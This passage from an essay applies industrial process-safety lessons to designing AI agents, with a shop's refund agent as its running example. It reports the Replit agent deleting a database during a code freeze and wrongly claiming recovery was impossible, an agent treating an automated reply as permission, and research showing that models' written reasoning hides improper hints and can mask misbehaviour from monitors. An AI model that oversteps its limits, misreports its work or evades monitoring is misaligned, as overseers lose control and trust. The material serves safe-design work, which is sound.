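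An agent with an administrator's credential could also destroy the means of recovery by deleting the snapshots, emptying the store of deleted tickets or setting the 30-day delay to zero. The shop can let the agent create snapshots but not delete them, and reserve deletion for an account the agent can't reach. It should also practise restoring data from time to time and compare the result with the original, because neither a backup's existence nor an agent's report proves that recovery works.

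A company may also give an agent more access because recovery is easy. If undo cuts the harm from an average mistake to a tenth, but the company then lets the agent do ten times as much, the total expected harm is unchanged. The worst case is probably worse, since some of the new access will allow actions that nobody can undo. The company can avoid this by setting permissions as if undo didn't exist, but then the agent couldn't do some of the work that undo makes practical.

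Finally, a system that repairs its mistakes without reporting them can hide a recurring fault. Perera and colleagues gave SagaLLM a scheduling problem with no solution and removed its usual limits. It made and abandoned plans 10 times, ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions and used 5 million tokens before it stopped. The researchers had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it, so the original might behave differently, but any system that retries without a limit can get stuck like this. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar limit and goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The shop could likewise count every reversal and have an employee investigate when the same step fails three times, even if the software has repaired the damage each time.

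## Showing what an agent is doing

People have to notice an agent's mistake before they can reverse it. Kletz's translucent tank makes mistakes easy to notice because the operator sees the liquid itself rather than a gauge that may have stuck. Kletz listed the tank as a way of eliminating equipment, since the plant may not need a level indicator, and gave the operator's better view as a further advantage.

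Most equipment can't work like this, because steel vessels are opaque and the operators of a large plant sit in a control room far from most of it. They depend on instruments, which may measure something other than what the operators want to know.

### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed and disregarded other signs that it hadn't. The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, and water equal to more than a third of the cooling system's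 capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes. The operators could have stopped the leak at any time by closing a second valve. Staff at another plant, Davis-Besse, had done that about 20 minutes into a similar leak in 1977.

The Kemeny Commission found that the light had been added because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. Someone had recognised that the operators couldn't see whether the valve was open, but the light didn't show the valve's actual position.

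An accurate instrument also misled the operators. It showed a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. They cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. But the level in the pressurizer was a poor guide to the level in the reactor, and the core was losing its water. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if the operators had left the supply alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

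### The refinery valve

In April 2004, a crew at the Ciniza oil refinery in New Mexico had to remove a pump containing alkylate, a highly flammable ingredient of gasoline. An operator turned the wrench that served as a valve's handle until it lay across the pipe. That position normally means this type of valve is closed, so people standing next to it thought it was closed when it was open.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigation report *Oil Refinery Fire and Explosion* (2005) explains that the refinery had replaced the valve's original gears with a two-foot bar in a square collar. Workers sometimes took the bar off so that people could walk past, then put the collar back on in the wrong direction.

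The valve also had a proper position indicator, which correctly showed that it was open, but the wrench was much easier to see. One mechanic noticed the indicator before he went to fetch materials but didn't mention it to anyone. When he returned, a colleague told him that the valve was closed. He then worked on the other side of the pump, where he saw the wrench and also concluded that the valve was closed. Meanwhile, the operator and the colleague had locked and tagged the open valve as shut.

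The operator also disconnected a hose to check that the pump wasn't under pressure. Liquid ran out for a few seconds and stopped. The crew concluded that the pressure was gone, but a blockage in the line had stopped the flow. When they separated the pump from its case, alkylate at 350°F burst out and caught fire. The accident injured six employees and caused more than $13 million in damage.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) later used the case to warn plant workers about equipment that doesn't work as people expect. Its *Equipment should operate the way you expect!* (2006) points out that people may remember a device's peculiarities when they have time to think but forget them in an emergency.

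CSB also retells one of Kletz's cases. The markings showing a valve's position were hard to see, so operators marked its central bolt instead. During later maintenance, someone put two washers under the bolt, so the new marks no longer matched the valve's position. The operators still followed them, and the misdirected flow led to an explosion.

A display should therefore show the state itself, rather than an order to change it or a report that it has changed. Ciniza also shows that people may overlook an accurate display if a misleading one is easier to see, and that a blocked line can look the same as an empty pump. The fixed-stem drain valve at Caribbean Petroleum had no display.

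### What an observer needs to see

When the online shop's refund agent pays a customer $40, an employee could find out in several ways:

- The agent writes that it has refunded $40.
- The program that carries out the agent's tool calls records that it sent a refund request.
- The payment service records that it accepted the request.
- The balance of the refund account falls by $40.

The agent's sentence is its own report of what it did. The request it sends to the payment service is an order, like the signal at Three Mile Island, which showed only that a command to close the valve had been sent. The payment service may accept a request and reject it later, for example because the customer has closed her account. The account balance is the closest to the translucent tank, which shows its level directly, although the balance doesn't show who received the money. If the balance falls by $24,900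 on a day when the agent reports $24,000 in refunds, the employee knows that $900 is unexplained and needs the payment service's list to find out where it went.

An observer needs to know six things about an agent. The list below is a proposal, not a standard from either field.

| What the observer needs to know | Source outside the agent | Weaker self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The original request, which the software saves before the agent starts | The agent's restatement of the request |
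| Whose authority the agent is using | The service's log of which credential made each request, and a record of who issued it | The agent's statement that a manager approved the action |
| The action in progress | The service's list of requests it has received but not finished | The agent's running commentary |
| What has changed | Differences between the saved and current versions, and account balances | The agent's closing summary |
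| What remains reversible | The service's list of items it can still restore or cancel, with deadlines | The agent's statement that something can or can't be undone |
| Whether the agent is running or stopped | The computer's list of running programs, and the time of the last request from the agent's credential | The agent's message that it has stopped |

The original request matters because an agent's restatement can change it slightly. An agent asked to resolve the kettle complaints may describe its task as closing the kettle tickets, and then close them without helping anyone. An employee can spot the change only by comparing the restatement with the original request.

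An agent's own account makes it hard to establish whether the agent had permission to act, since it may have misunderstood. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. A separate approval system would have shown that nobody had given permission. Each agent also needs its own credential, or the service's log will show that an agent acted but not which one.

The service's log is usually a better record of what an agent did than the log of the agent's tool calls. The tool log includes each shell command but may not include everything the command does. If the agent runs a script that uses a stray password to alter the order database, the tool log might show only the script's name, while the database's log could show each altered order. When several agents work together, the record should include the messages between them, because errors can spread through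 those messages.

### Knowing that an agent has stopped

If the display changes to "stopped" as soon as an employee presses the stop button, it shows only that she gave the order, which was also the flaw in the valve light at Three Mile Island. The agent might be partway through a command, or a sub-agent might still be working. The display should show when she pressed the button, when the agent's credential was last used to make a request, and whether the payment service now refuses that credential.

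Actions the agent has already started may also continue after it stops. If the shop pays 600 refunds a day at an even rate and holds each one for an hour, about 25 are waiting at any time. An employee who stops a faulty agent needs to see that queue, because those refunds will go out unless someone cancels them.

### Keeping the record independent

A log that the agent can edit is only another self-report. The shop should decide, before anything goes wrong, to send its logs to an account that the agent can't change. At Three Mile Island, the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Investigators got much of their information from another recorder, which the reactor's manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed. The Kemeny Commission notes that the regulator didn't require plants to have such a recorder.

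Like the hose at Ciniza, an empty log is ambiguous. It may mean that the agent deleted nothing or that the log stopped working. The shop can tell which by running a small program that relabels a test ticket every 10 minutes. If the relabelling doesn't appear in the log, the log isn't working.

The prominence of each source also matters. The agent's closing message resembles the wrench because it is fluent, appears where the employee is already looking and takes seconds to read, while the payment service's list resembles the small indicator on the valve. The shop could have ordinary software show the payment service's figures at the top of the screen, with the agent's message below them. It also needs a rule for disagreements, such as having the software hold all refunds if the two totals differ until someone explains the difference. The mechanic at Ciniza had the right information, but no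 such rule required him to stop the job.

These displays have drawbacks. A full record contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the shop has another set of confidential data to protect. Somebody also has to maintain the connections to each service. A display is little help against an action as fast as the PocketOS deletion.

### The Replit deletion

An agent's account can be wrong even when it reports bad news. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds software from instructions in ordinary language, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin was trying out the agent and had asked for a code freeze, meaning that it should change nothing.

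According to a post by Lemkin reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Replit's agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He added that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. In either case, the remedy is to check the system that stores the backups. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups that users could restore with one click, according to NDTV.

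This false report of failure could have done harm, though designers tend to worry about agents that wrongly report success. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the data by hand or overwritten data he still needed. He also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, but such a score is still a self-report, even though it looks like a measurement.

Sources outside the agent can also be misleading. Railway's screen made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The shop's practice restorations are better evidence of whether its backups work, so the shop could display the date of the latest one and the number of orders recovered.

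Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent only plans. The separation limits effects, and the planning mode keeps the agent from acting. Neither would show users whether they can recover their data, though the rollback improvements might.

### Written reasoning as a status display

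Service logs show what an agent has done but not why, and they may show nothing until it is too late. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and an observer can read it to find out what an agent is considering. This text is less reliable than a view into a tank. A model uses its written reasoning to produce what comes next, but it also does calculations that never appear as text.

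Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much models' written reasoning leaves out in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured the answer. Others suggested misconduct, such as a statement that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

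Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For hints that suggested misconduct, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the scoring rewarded that answer. The models learned to use the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

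Figures like these limit what an observer can conclude from finding nothing wrong. Suppose a model uses an improper hint in 20 of 100 answers and mentions it in a quarter of them, with no false admissions. An inspector who reads all 100 finds 5 admissions. Among the 95 other answers, 15 used the hint:

15/95 ≈ 16%

Before reading the reasoning, the inspector would have put the chance of an improper answer at 20%. If the reasoning contains no admission, that chance falls only to 16%, but an admission makes it certain that the answer is improper. The reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't.

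The experiment may understate how useful the text is for harder work. A model can take a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long plan. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR ran a similar experiment with hints that were difficult to decode, and the models' reasoning almost always showed that they were using them. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors were generally better at detecting misbehaviour when they saw a model's reasoning as well as its actions, rather than its actions alone. Longer reasoning was also generally easier to monitor. Reasoning was useful in a real incident too, when the investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned from it that the agents knew the attack was outside their task.

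Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and institutes, took a middle position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that readable reasoning gives observers a valuable but fragile way to detect a model's intention to misbehave. Observers may lose it if developers train models mainly on results, which doesn't reward clear text, or adopt designs in which models reason without words. Training a model against a monitor can also teach it to keep misbehaving while its reasoning looks harmless. They recommended that developers measure how well observers can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

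Their concern about fragility now looks justified. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. A company that tested its monitoring on an older model therefore can't assume the monitoring works as well on a newer one, even if the newer model is better at the job.

The shop could use the refund agent's reasoning as grounds for suspicion, but never to dismiss suspicion raised by other evidence. The software should hold the refund if the agent writes that a customer's claim looks false and then tries to pay her anyway. It should also hold the refund if the order database has no record of a return, even when the agent's reasoning looks sound.

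### When there is too much to see

Adding displays and warnings doesn't always make a system's state clearer. More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some of the indicators they needed were on the back of the control panel. The Kemeny Commission notes that the plant's design firm had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

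The refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had a worse flood of alarms in July 1994, which lasted five hours before an explosion, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the control system showed a shut valve as open and that the screens gave no overview of the process.

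HSE advises that every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. By this standard, a message that needs no action belongs in a log. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects numerical targets from industry standards:

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
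| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

The target of one alarm in 10 minutes reflects the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. At Milford Haven, the rate in the last 11 minutes was equivalent to 250 alarms in 10 minutes. The guidance also suggests giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Priorities don't help the operator choose which alarm to handle first if every alarm is marked urgent.

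These targets are for large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. A person reviewing refunds, for example, may need less than 10 minutes for each alarm. But the same questions apply to an agent's alerts, including how many arrive at once and what the person should do about each.

### Thirty-three flags for three wrong refunds

Suppose 3 of the refund agent's 600 daily refunds are wrong. The shop adds a program that flags 90% of wrong refunds and also flags 5% of correct ones by mistake. On an average day it produces:

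- correct flags: 0.90 × 3 = 2.7
- false flags: 0.05 × 597 = 29.85
- total: 32.55

If a program flags 90% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones, only 1 flag in 12 is justified, because correct refunds are so much more common. An employee gets about 33 flags a day, of which fewer than 3 are real.

Over an eight-hour shift, 33 flags is one about every 15 minutes. That is within the plant guidance, so the number of flags isn't the main problem. The problem is what the employee learns from them. After 11 false flags for each real one, she may start clearing them without looking. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If she did no better with flagged refunds, she would stop about one wrong refund every three days:

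2.7 × 0.136 ≈ 0.37 a day

Refunds are different from commands, and she might do much better. But the shop can't assume the program's 90% is the share of wrong refunds it will prevent.

A stricter program would raise fewer false flags and miss more wrong refunds. The figures in this table are illustrative:

| Wrong refunds flagged | Correct refunds flagged | Flags a day | Real flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
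|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 33 | 2.7 | 8% |
| 80% | 1% | 8 | 2.4 | 29% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 2 | 1.8 | 75% |

The middle version looks like the best choice for this shop. It gives up 0.3 real flags a day and removes about 24 false ones, so the employee has time to examine each case properly. The strictest version would suit a shop whose employee has only a few minutes to spare.

Checking flagged refunds against different evidence, such as the courier's records, can also cut the false flags. If this second check keeps 90% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones, the original 33 flags fall to about 5, of which 2.4 are real. As with the shop's two checkers, the gain is smaller if both checks rely on the same faulty data.

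As the agent improves, a smaller share of the program's flags are real errors. If the agent improves until only 1 refund in 600 is wrong, the program still flags about 30 correct refunds a day, and only 1 flag in 34 is a real error. The shop should therefore recalculate these figures whenever it changes the model or the program.

The three wrong refunds cost only $120 a day, at an average of $40 each. A bigger risk to the shop is a day when the agent misreads the returns policy and approves all 2,000 tickets, including 1,400 that it should refuse. The program would then produce 1,290 flags, or one every 22 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Of these, 1,260 would be correct and only 30 false, but the employee could not work through them all. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that alarm systems are most useful when a plant is unstable, and that this is when most of them fail.

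On such a day the employee needs a single alarm for the common cause. The agent normally approves 25 refunds an hour, but after misreading the policy it would approve about 83. An alarm set at 50 an hour would go off within the first hour, and the software could group the individual flags under it. The alarm should have a defined response, such as pausing refunds and reading 10 of the recent approvals. A faulty batch of kettles could also set off the alarm, and reading the 10 approvals should show which cause it was.

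If the kettles caused the alarm, the employee will want to silence it. Plant operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time and then automatically restores it. The shop could let her shelve this one until the end of the day. If she could only switch it off, she might forget to switch it back on, and the shop would have no warning the next time the agent misread the policy.

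## Checking a finished design and settling conflicts between the principles

A limit, a backup or an alarm can look right in a design and still fail when somebody needs it. Before the online shop lets its refund agent handle real money, a reviewer who didn't build the system should try to make each protection fail. The reviewer can do most of this on a copy of the system, using test orders placed by employees. But the reviewer has to test the live credential and the live backup, because a copied credential may have different permissions and a copied backup may be easier to restore.

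### Six checks in order

The limits come first because the later checks introduce faults on purpose. If a limit were missing, the test could do harm, as Anthropic's hacking exercises did when nobody had checked for an internet connection.

| Check | What the reviewer does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Credential | Uses the agent's credential to refund a test order that has no open ticket, then to delete a dummy backup | The services refuse both requests but accept a refund for a test order that has a ticket |
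| 2. Allowance | Puts $100 in a test refund account and requests three refunds of $40 | Two go through, the payment service refuses the third, and an employee gets an alert |
| 3. Backup | Asks an employee to restore the order database to a spare computer, and times it | Every order in the backup returns, in less time than the shop can manage without the database |
| 4. Wrong result | Gives the agent that looks up orders a false delivery date | No refund goes out, and the next day no agent's notes or files contain the date |
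| 5. False report | Changes the agent's closing message so that it claims a refund the agent never made | An employee who looks at the screen can tell that the shop paid nothing |
| 6. Stop | Stops the agent after it has paid one refund and queued two | The payment service refuses the credential, the two refunds stay unpaid, and a restart doesn't repeat the first |

In the first check, the reviewer sends the requests directly with the agent's credential instead of asking the agent to send them. An agent might refuse to delete a backup even though its credential allows the deletion, and it may agree tomorrow. The reviewer also sends the permitted refund to confirm that the credential works, because the deletion would also fail if the credential had expired.

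For the second check, the reviewer should leave $20 in the account and then request two $15 refunds at the same moment. Only one refund should go through.

Timing for the third check starts when the employee learns that the data is gone, so it includes finding the right password. The shop also has to decide how much recent work it could re-enter by hand, because restoring from a nightly backup can lose almost a day's orders.

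One clean result in the fourth check proves little. Suppose the reviewer plants n different errors and the shop stops them all. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 20 errors, p is about 14%. The reviewer would need about 300 clean trials to bring p down to 1%, and the planted errors would still have to resemble the ones the agents will meet.

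The employee in the fifth check shouldn't know which messages are false. Some of the false messages should state that the agent didn't make a refund when it did. The reviewer should repeat the sixth check at different moments, especially while the agent is waiting to hear whether a payment has gone through.

If the design fails a check, the reviewer should repeat the earlier checks after the repair, because the repair may introduce a new fault. For example, an engineer might fix the stop button by giving it an administrator's credential that the agent can also read.

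### A worksheet row for the refund agent

Changing a design is expensive by the time a reviewer can run these checks, so chemical engineers also review designs on paper. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team takes one part of a plant at a time and uses guidewords to imagine what could go wrong. *Inherently Safer Design Analysis Approaches*, a guide on the state of New Jersey's website, shows how to include inherently safer design in a HAZOP.

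In the guide's example, the team examines the feed to a reactor. The guideword "as well as" prompts them to ask what else might enter, and they realise that water could get in and cause a runaway reaction. They look first for a way to remove the hazard, then to reduce it, and finally for devices and procedures to control it. They recommend drawing the feed from a tank without a water problem, cutting the water connections from three to one, and improving the operating procedure.

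The same guideword works for the refund agent:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the system | The agent's payment credential |
| Intent | To refund customers who are owed money |
| Guideword and deviation | "As well as": the agent refunds orders that nobody has complained about as well as the ones in its tickets |
| Causes | A misread policy, hostile text in a ticket, or a wrong result from another agent |
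| Consequence | Up to $9 million in refunds, most of it very hard to recover |
| Existing safeguards | The agent's instructions, and an employee who checks the totals each morning |
| Severity, likelihood, risk | 4, 2, 4 |
| Opportunities | Remove the credential's power over orders without a ticket; reduce the money available |
| Feasibility | The payment company must accept narrow tokens, and the shop must build a service to issue them; the allowance needs only a separate account |
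| Recommendations | 1. Issue a token for one order at a time. 2. Keep $36,000 a day in the refund account. 3. Set an alarm for unusually fast refunds. |
| Status | A named owner, a date, and the result of checks 1 and 2 |

The team can use other guidewords to add more rows. "No" might lead them to consider a refund that the agent reports but never pays, and "other than" might lead them to consider a payment that goes to the wrong customer.

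The three numbers come from the New Jersey guide's scales, which run from 1 to 4. A likelihood of 2 means the event could happen during the life of the facility. At the highest severity, the guide's matrix gives a risk of 4 for every likelihood except the lowest, "not expected to occur in life of facility". The shop therefore only has to decide whether it can honestly expect the agent never to go wrong, and doesn't need a precise estimate of how often it will.

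The guide rates losses only with one to four dollar signs, so each company has to decide what amounts they stand for. If the shop counts a loss of $72,000 as severity 2, the allowance lowers the risk from 4 to 3. The guide also classes narrowing a planned pipe from 6 inches to 4 as eliminating a hazardous condition, though a 4-inch pipe can still leak, so a team should write down what can still go wrong after each change.

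*Inherent Safety* (Edwards, Foster and colleagues, 2015) describes how the engineering consultancy Granherne fills in such worksheets. Granherne holds a workshop before the formal hazard study, so that engineers can question the basic design before a fixed procedure narrows the discussion. Beforehand, the organisers talk to the designers and enter the safety features already known. At the workshop, a facilitator leads a discussion among the lead engineers and operations representatives.

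*Inherently Safer Design* (Skinner, BP, 2018) also recommends a team, because one person rarely knows the hazard, the equipment and how staff really operate it. The shop could bring together the engineer who built the agent, the person who manages the refund account and an employee who answers tickets. The employee may be the only one who knows that colleagues paste passwords into tickets.

Guidewords and checklists can't supply knowledge the team lacks. Rayner Brown (2020), in *Inherently Safer Design Protocol for Process Hazard Analysis*, reviewed the lists engineers use and found many of the questions so broad that they mostly restate the principles. Skinner warns that a checklist can also narrow people's thinking, and suggests including a prompt to look for ideas beyond the list.

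A design needs to be reviewed more than once. Contra Costa Health Services' *Annual Performance Review & Evaluation* (2014) describes county rules that require a plant to look for inherently safer options every five years, while designing anything new, and before a major change that could cause a serious accident. Recommendations from hazard studies and accident investigations can also trigger a review. The shop could review its design on the same occasions and whenever it changes the model, which may happen several times a year.

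### Deciding between two hazards

A team that works through several rows will find that a remedy in one makes another worse. It helps to remember that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives the example of water-based paint, which is safer than solvent-based paint with respect to fire. But microorganisms can grow in it, so manufacturers have to add a biocide.

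Sometimes a better design eases the conflict. Early air bags protected people in serious collisions but injured or killed some small passengers in mild ones. Telling children to sit in the back helped, and so did letting owners disarm the bags, though a disarmed bag gave no protection in a serious crash. Later air bags inflated with less energy, which reduced the harm while still protecting people in serious collisions.

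For each conflict, the shop can identify both hazards and whom each would hurt, then look for a change that reduces one without adding much to the other. If it finds none, it should prioritize preventing the irreparable harm.

**Isolation and observation.** A sandbox with no network connection keeps data from leaving, but it may also keep the log from leaving. If the software deletes the sandbox after each task, it deletes the log too. The shop can have the host computer, which the agent doesn't control, copy the log out. The agent must not be able to choose where the log goes or receive anything back. Any model that reads the log should have no tools, like CaMeL's quarantined model. For a task that involves no credentials or live data, the shop could reasonably accept losing the log.

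**Logs and privacy.** If the shop logs the full text of 2,000 tickets a day and keeps it for 90 days, a thief could steal 180,000 tickets. To investigate most wrong refunds, an employee needs only the order number, the amount, the time and the credential used. The shop can keep those details for a year and the full text for 14 days, which reduces the number of stored tickets to 28,000. However, it then can't find the hostile text behind an attack that it discovers more than 14 days later. The right period depends on how long the shop usually takes to notice a problem.

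**Undo and deletion.** A customer may ask the shop to erase her data before the 30-day delay on deleted tickets ends, and European data protection law, for example, often gives her the right to have this done. Her request needs a separate route from the agent's deletions. An employee handles it and checks the customer's identity and account, which replaces the delay as the protection against mistakes. The agent shouldn't be able to use this route, since an attacker could make the agent erase evidence.

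Restoring last night's backup would bring the erased customer's record back. The shop therefore needs a list of the customer numbers it has erased, and someone must delete those records again after every restoration. The reviewer can include this in the third check.

**More checkers.** Each extra checker is another program that can fail, and it may share the first one's weaknesses. The shop can test a candidate on refunds that it already knows were wrong. Suppose the existing checker catches 90 out of 100:

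| Candidate | Wrong refunds it catches alone | Catches among the 10 that the first checker missed | Total with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second language model | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| A fixed rule based on courier records | 30 | 6 | 96 |

The model looks better on its own, but the rule adds more to the design. Whichever the shop chooses, the new checker should be able to hold a refund but not pay one, so that its failure delays refunds instead of losing money.

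As in CaMeL, separating the agent that reads tickets from the one that pays keeps hostile text in a ticket from reaching the agent that pays. But each further split adds paths for errors, since two agents have one channel between them and four can have six. The shop should therefore split a task only where the steps need different credentials. Looking up an order and applying the returns policy don't move money, so the agent that reads tickets could do both. It should pass on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list.

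A design change can also move risk to people outside the design. The National Research Council describes a plant that installs a smaller storage tank and must then replace rail deliveries with trucks. A truck carries about a tenth as much as a rail car, so more shipments travel by road, and the risk moves to people along the route. Similarly, if the refund agent can no longer handle unusual cases, an employee with a more powerful credential will handle them, perhaps in a hurry. The shop should count her mistakes when it compares the designs.

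### Adding up the scores

Some teams settle conflicts by scoring the options. Skinner describes a BP team that had to choose one of three sites for new equipment at a fuel terminal. The first was easy to reach but close to a neighbour's control room. The third lay inside a bund, a wall that would contain leaks, but needed long pipe runs with many joints. The team scored each site from 0 to 10 against five safety goals, with lower scores being better, and chose the second site as a compromise.

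The totals were almost equal, and Skinner says the numbers have no scientific basis. The discussion was more useful because it led the team to reduce the number of joints and ask whether the terminal's own staff could run the equipment.

Adding scores can also hide a severe risk. A design that scores 10, 0 and 0 has a lower, and therefore better, total than one that scores 5, 5 and 5, although a 10 on Skinner's scale can mean a major accident risk that nobody can control effectively. The shop should reject any design with an unacceptable worst case before adding up the scores. More elaborate indexes don't avoid this problem. The National Research Council found no agreed measure of inherent safety, and noted that many indexes combine different hazards using weights whose origin is unclear.

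### Whether reviews have made plants safer

The evidence from chemical plants is weaker than you might expect for a method this old. In *An analysis of CSB investigation reports concerning the hierarchy of controls*, Amyotte, Macdonald and Khan (2011) found more than 200 examples of safety measures in 63 documents from Chemical Safety Board investigations. Of these, 36% were inherent, 8% passive, 14% active and 42% procedural. In *CSB Investigation Reports and the Hierarchy of Controls*, Amyotte and Khan (2018) studied 25 reports from 2009 to 2016 and again found procedural measures most often. Rayner Brown gives the inherent share in that study as 19%.

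These figures show which measures came up in investigations. The Board investigates plants where something has already gone wrong, so the figures can't show whether plants that hold reviews have fewer accidents. Amyotte and Khan write that the Board had increasingly recognised the value of inherent safety, and the lower share of inherent safety measures doesn't prove that investigators lost interest in it.

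Since 2008, New Jersey has required all plants covered by its toxic-chemicals law to review inherently safer options, but they don't have to adopt the ones they find feasible. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022) covers 91 reports from 2016 to mid-2021. In 37 of them, plants had adopted or scheduled a total of 118 new measures. No plant had completely stopped using one of the regulated substances as a direct result of its review.

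Many of the 118 measures, such as leak detectors, automatic shut-offs and better alarms, were not inherent in Kletz's sense. They can still be useful, and most of the plants had been through at least one earlier review, so the simpler changes may already have been made. But a count of "inherently safer" measures is a poor measure of how much hazard a plant has removed.

Contra Costa County's figures have the same problem. Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022) lists 14 inherently safer measures for the Phillips 66 refinery in Rodeo in one year but labels only 4 of them inherent. Five of the others changed equipment or added alarms.

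The county adopted its rules after a series of accidents in the 1990s. *Applying Inherently Safer Systems* reports that more than 20,000 people sought medical attention after one release. The county says that major accidents have become less severe since the rules took effect, with a few exceptions. The county can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reviews, because there are so few plants and no comparison group.

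One exception was the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, where a city ordinance nearly identical to the county's already applied. CSB's *Status Change Summary Contra Costa County (Chevron R07) C AAA* (2018) suggests that a proper analysis could have shown the need for a more corrosion-resistant pipe. The county's rules then called for inherently safer options mainly in new processes and in response to hazard studies, so an old pipe could be overlooked if the hazard study had missed its danger. The county widened its rules in 2014.

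Serious incidents have continued. Contra Costa Health called a fire at the Martinez refinery the latest in a string of safety incidents there over two and a half years. According to the Contra Costa Herald, a court entered a final judgment in February 2026 over the refinery's violations from 2020 to 2024, which included fires, leaking tanks and a release of catalyst dust over parts of the town.

### Industry's objections

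Companies have resisted these reviews for several reasons. Edwards (2004), in *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety?*, sorted 39 reasons that safety specialists gave for not using inherently safer design. Twenty-five were doubts about the benefits or a preference for traditional methods. Seven were that the plant was safe enough or that no rule required a change, and the other seven were a lack of suitable methods.

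Edwards replied that companies often misjudge the cost. Early in a project, they base their estimate for a new plant on the cost of older plants with all their protective equipment, so a simpler design that needs less protection appears to save nothing. A company could make the same mistake with an agent if it counted the work of issuing narrow credentials but not the monitoring those credentials make unnecessary.

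Regulators have also limited when a company can reject a safer option because of cost. Under a rule that Contra Costa Health quotes, lower profits or higher costs alone don't make the option infeasible. The company must show that the financial effect would be severe enough to make it impractical.

Several food plants in New Jersey had better grounds for refusing to replace ammonia refrigeration with carbon dioxide systems. They cited the expense, but also the higher pressures and greater danger of suffocation. A rule requiring every feasible substitution could have increased those hazards at the plants.

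### Measuring whether a review finds faults

For AI agents, the evidence comes mainly from incident reports and tests of single safeguards. PocketOS's overpowered token supports the first check, the failed recoveries that Hapuarachchi collected support the third, and the false notice that Xie and colleagues planted supports the fourth. But like the Board's investigations, incident reports leave out systems that had the same weaknesses and came to no harm. The companies involved also wrote many of the reports or supplied the records for them.

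A direct comparison would need many companies. Suppose 2% of agent systems have a serious incident each year and a review halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would have to follow about 2,300 systems with the review and 2,300 without it for a year.

A company can more easily test whether a review finds faults. When Rayner Brown tried a review method on two past accidents, it identified measures that might have helped. But people who study a past accident already know what went wrong. Rayner Brown recommended trying the method in a working company to see whether it could find problems in advance.

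The shop could hide 10 weaknesses in a copy of its system, such as an administrator's password in an old ticket or a log that stopped last week, and ask a reviewer to look for problems. Suppose she finds 6 of the 10, along with 12 real weaknesses that nobody knew about. If the real ones are as easy to find as the planted ones, the system has about this many in all:

12 / 0.6 = 20

About 8 real weaknesses would then remain. The estimate is rough, and it will be too low if the real weaknesses are harder to find than the ones the shop planted.
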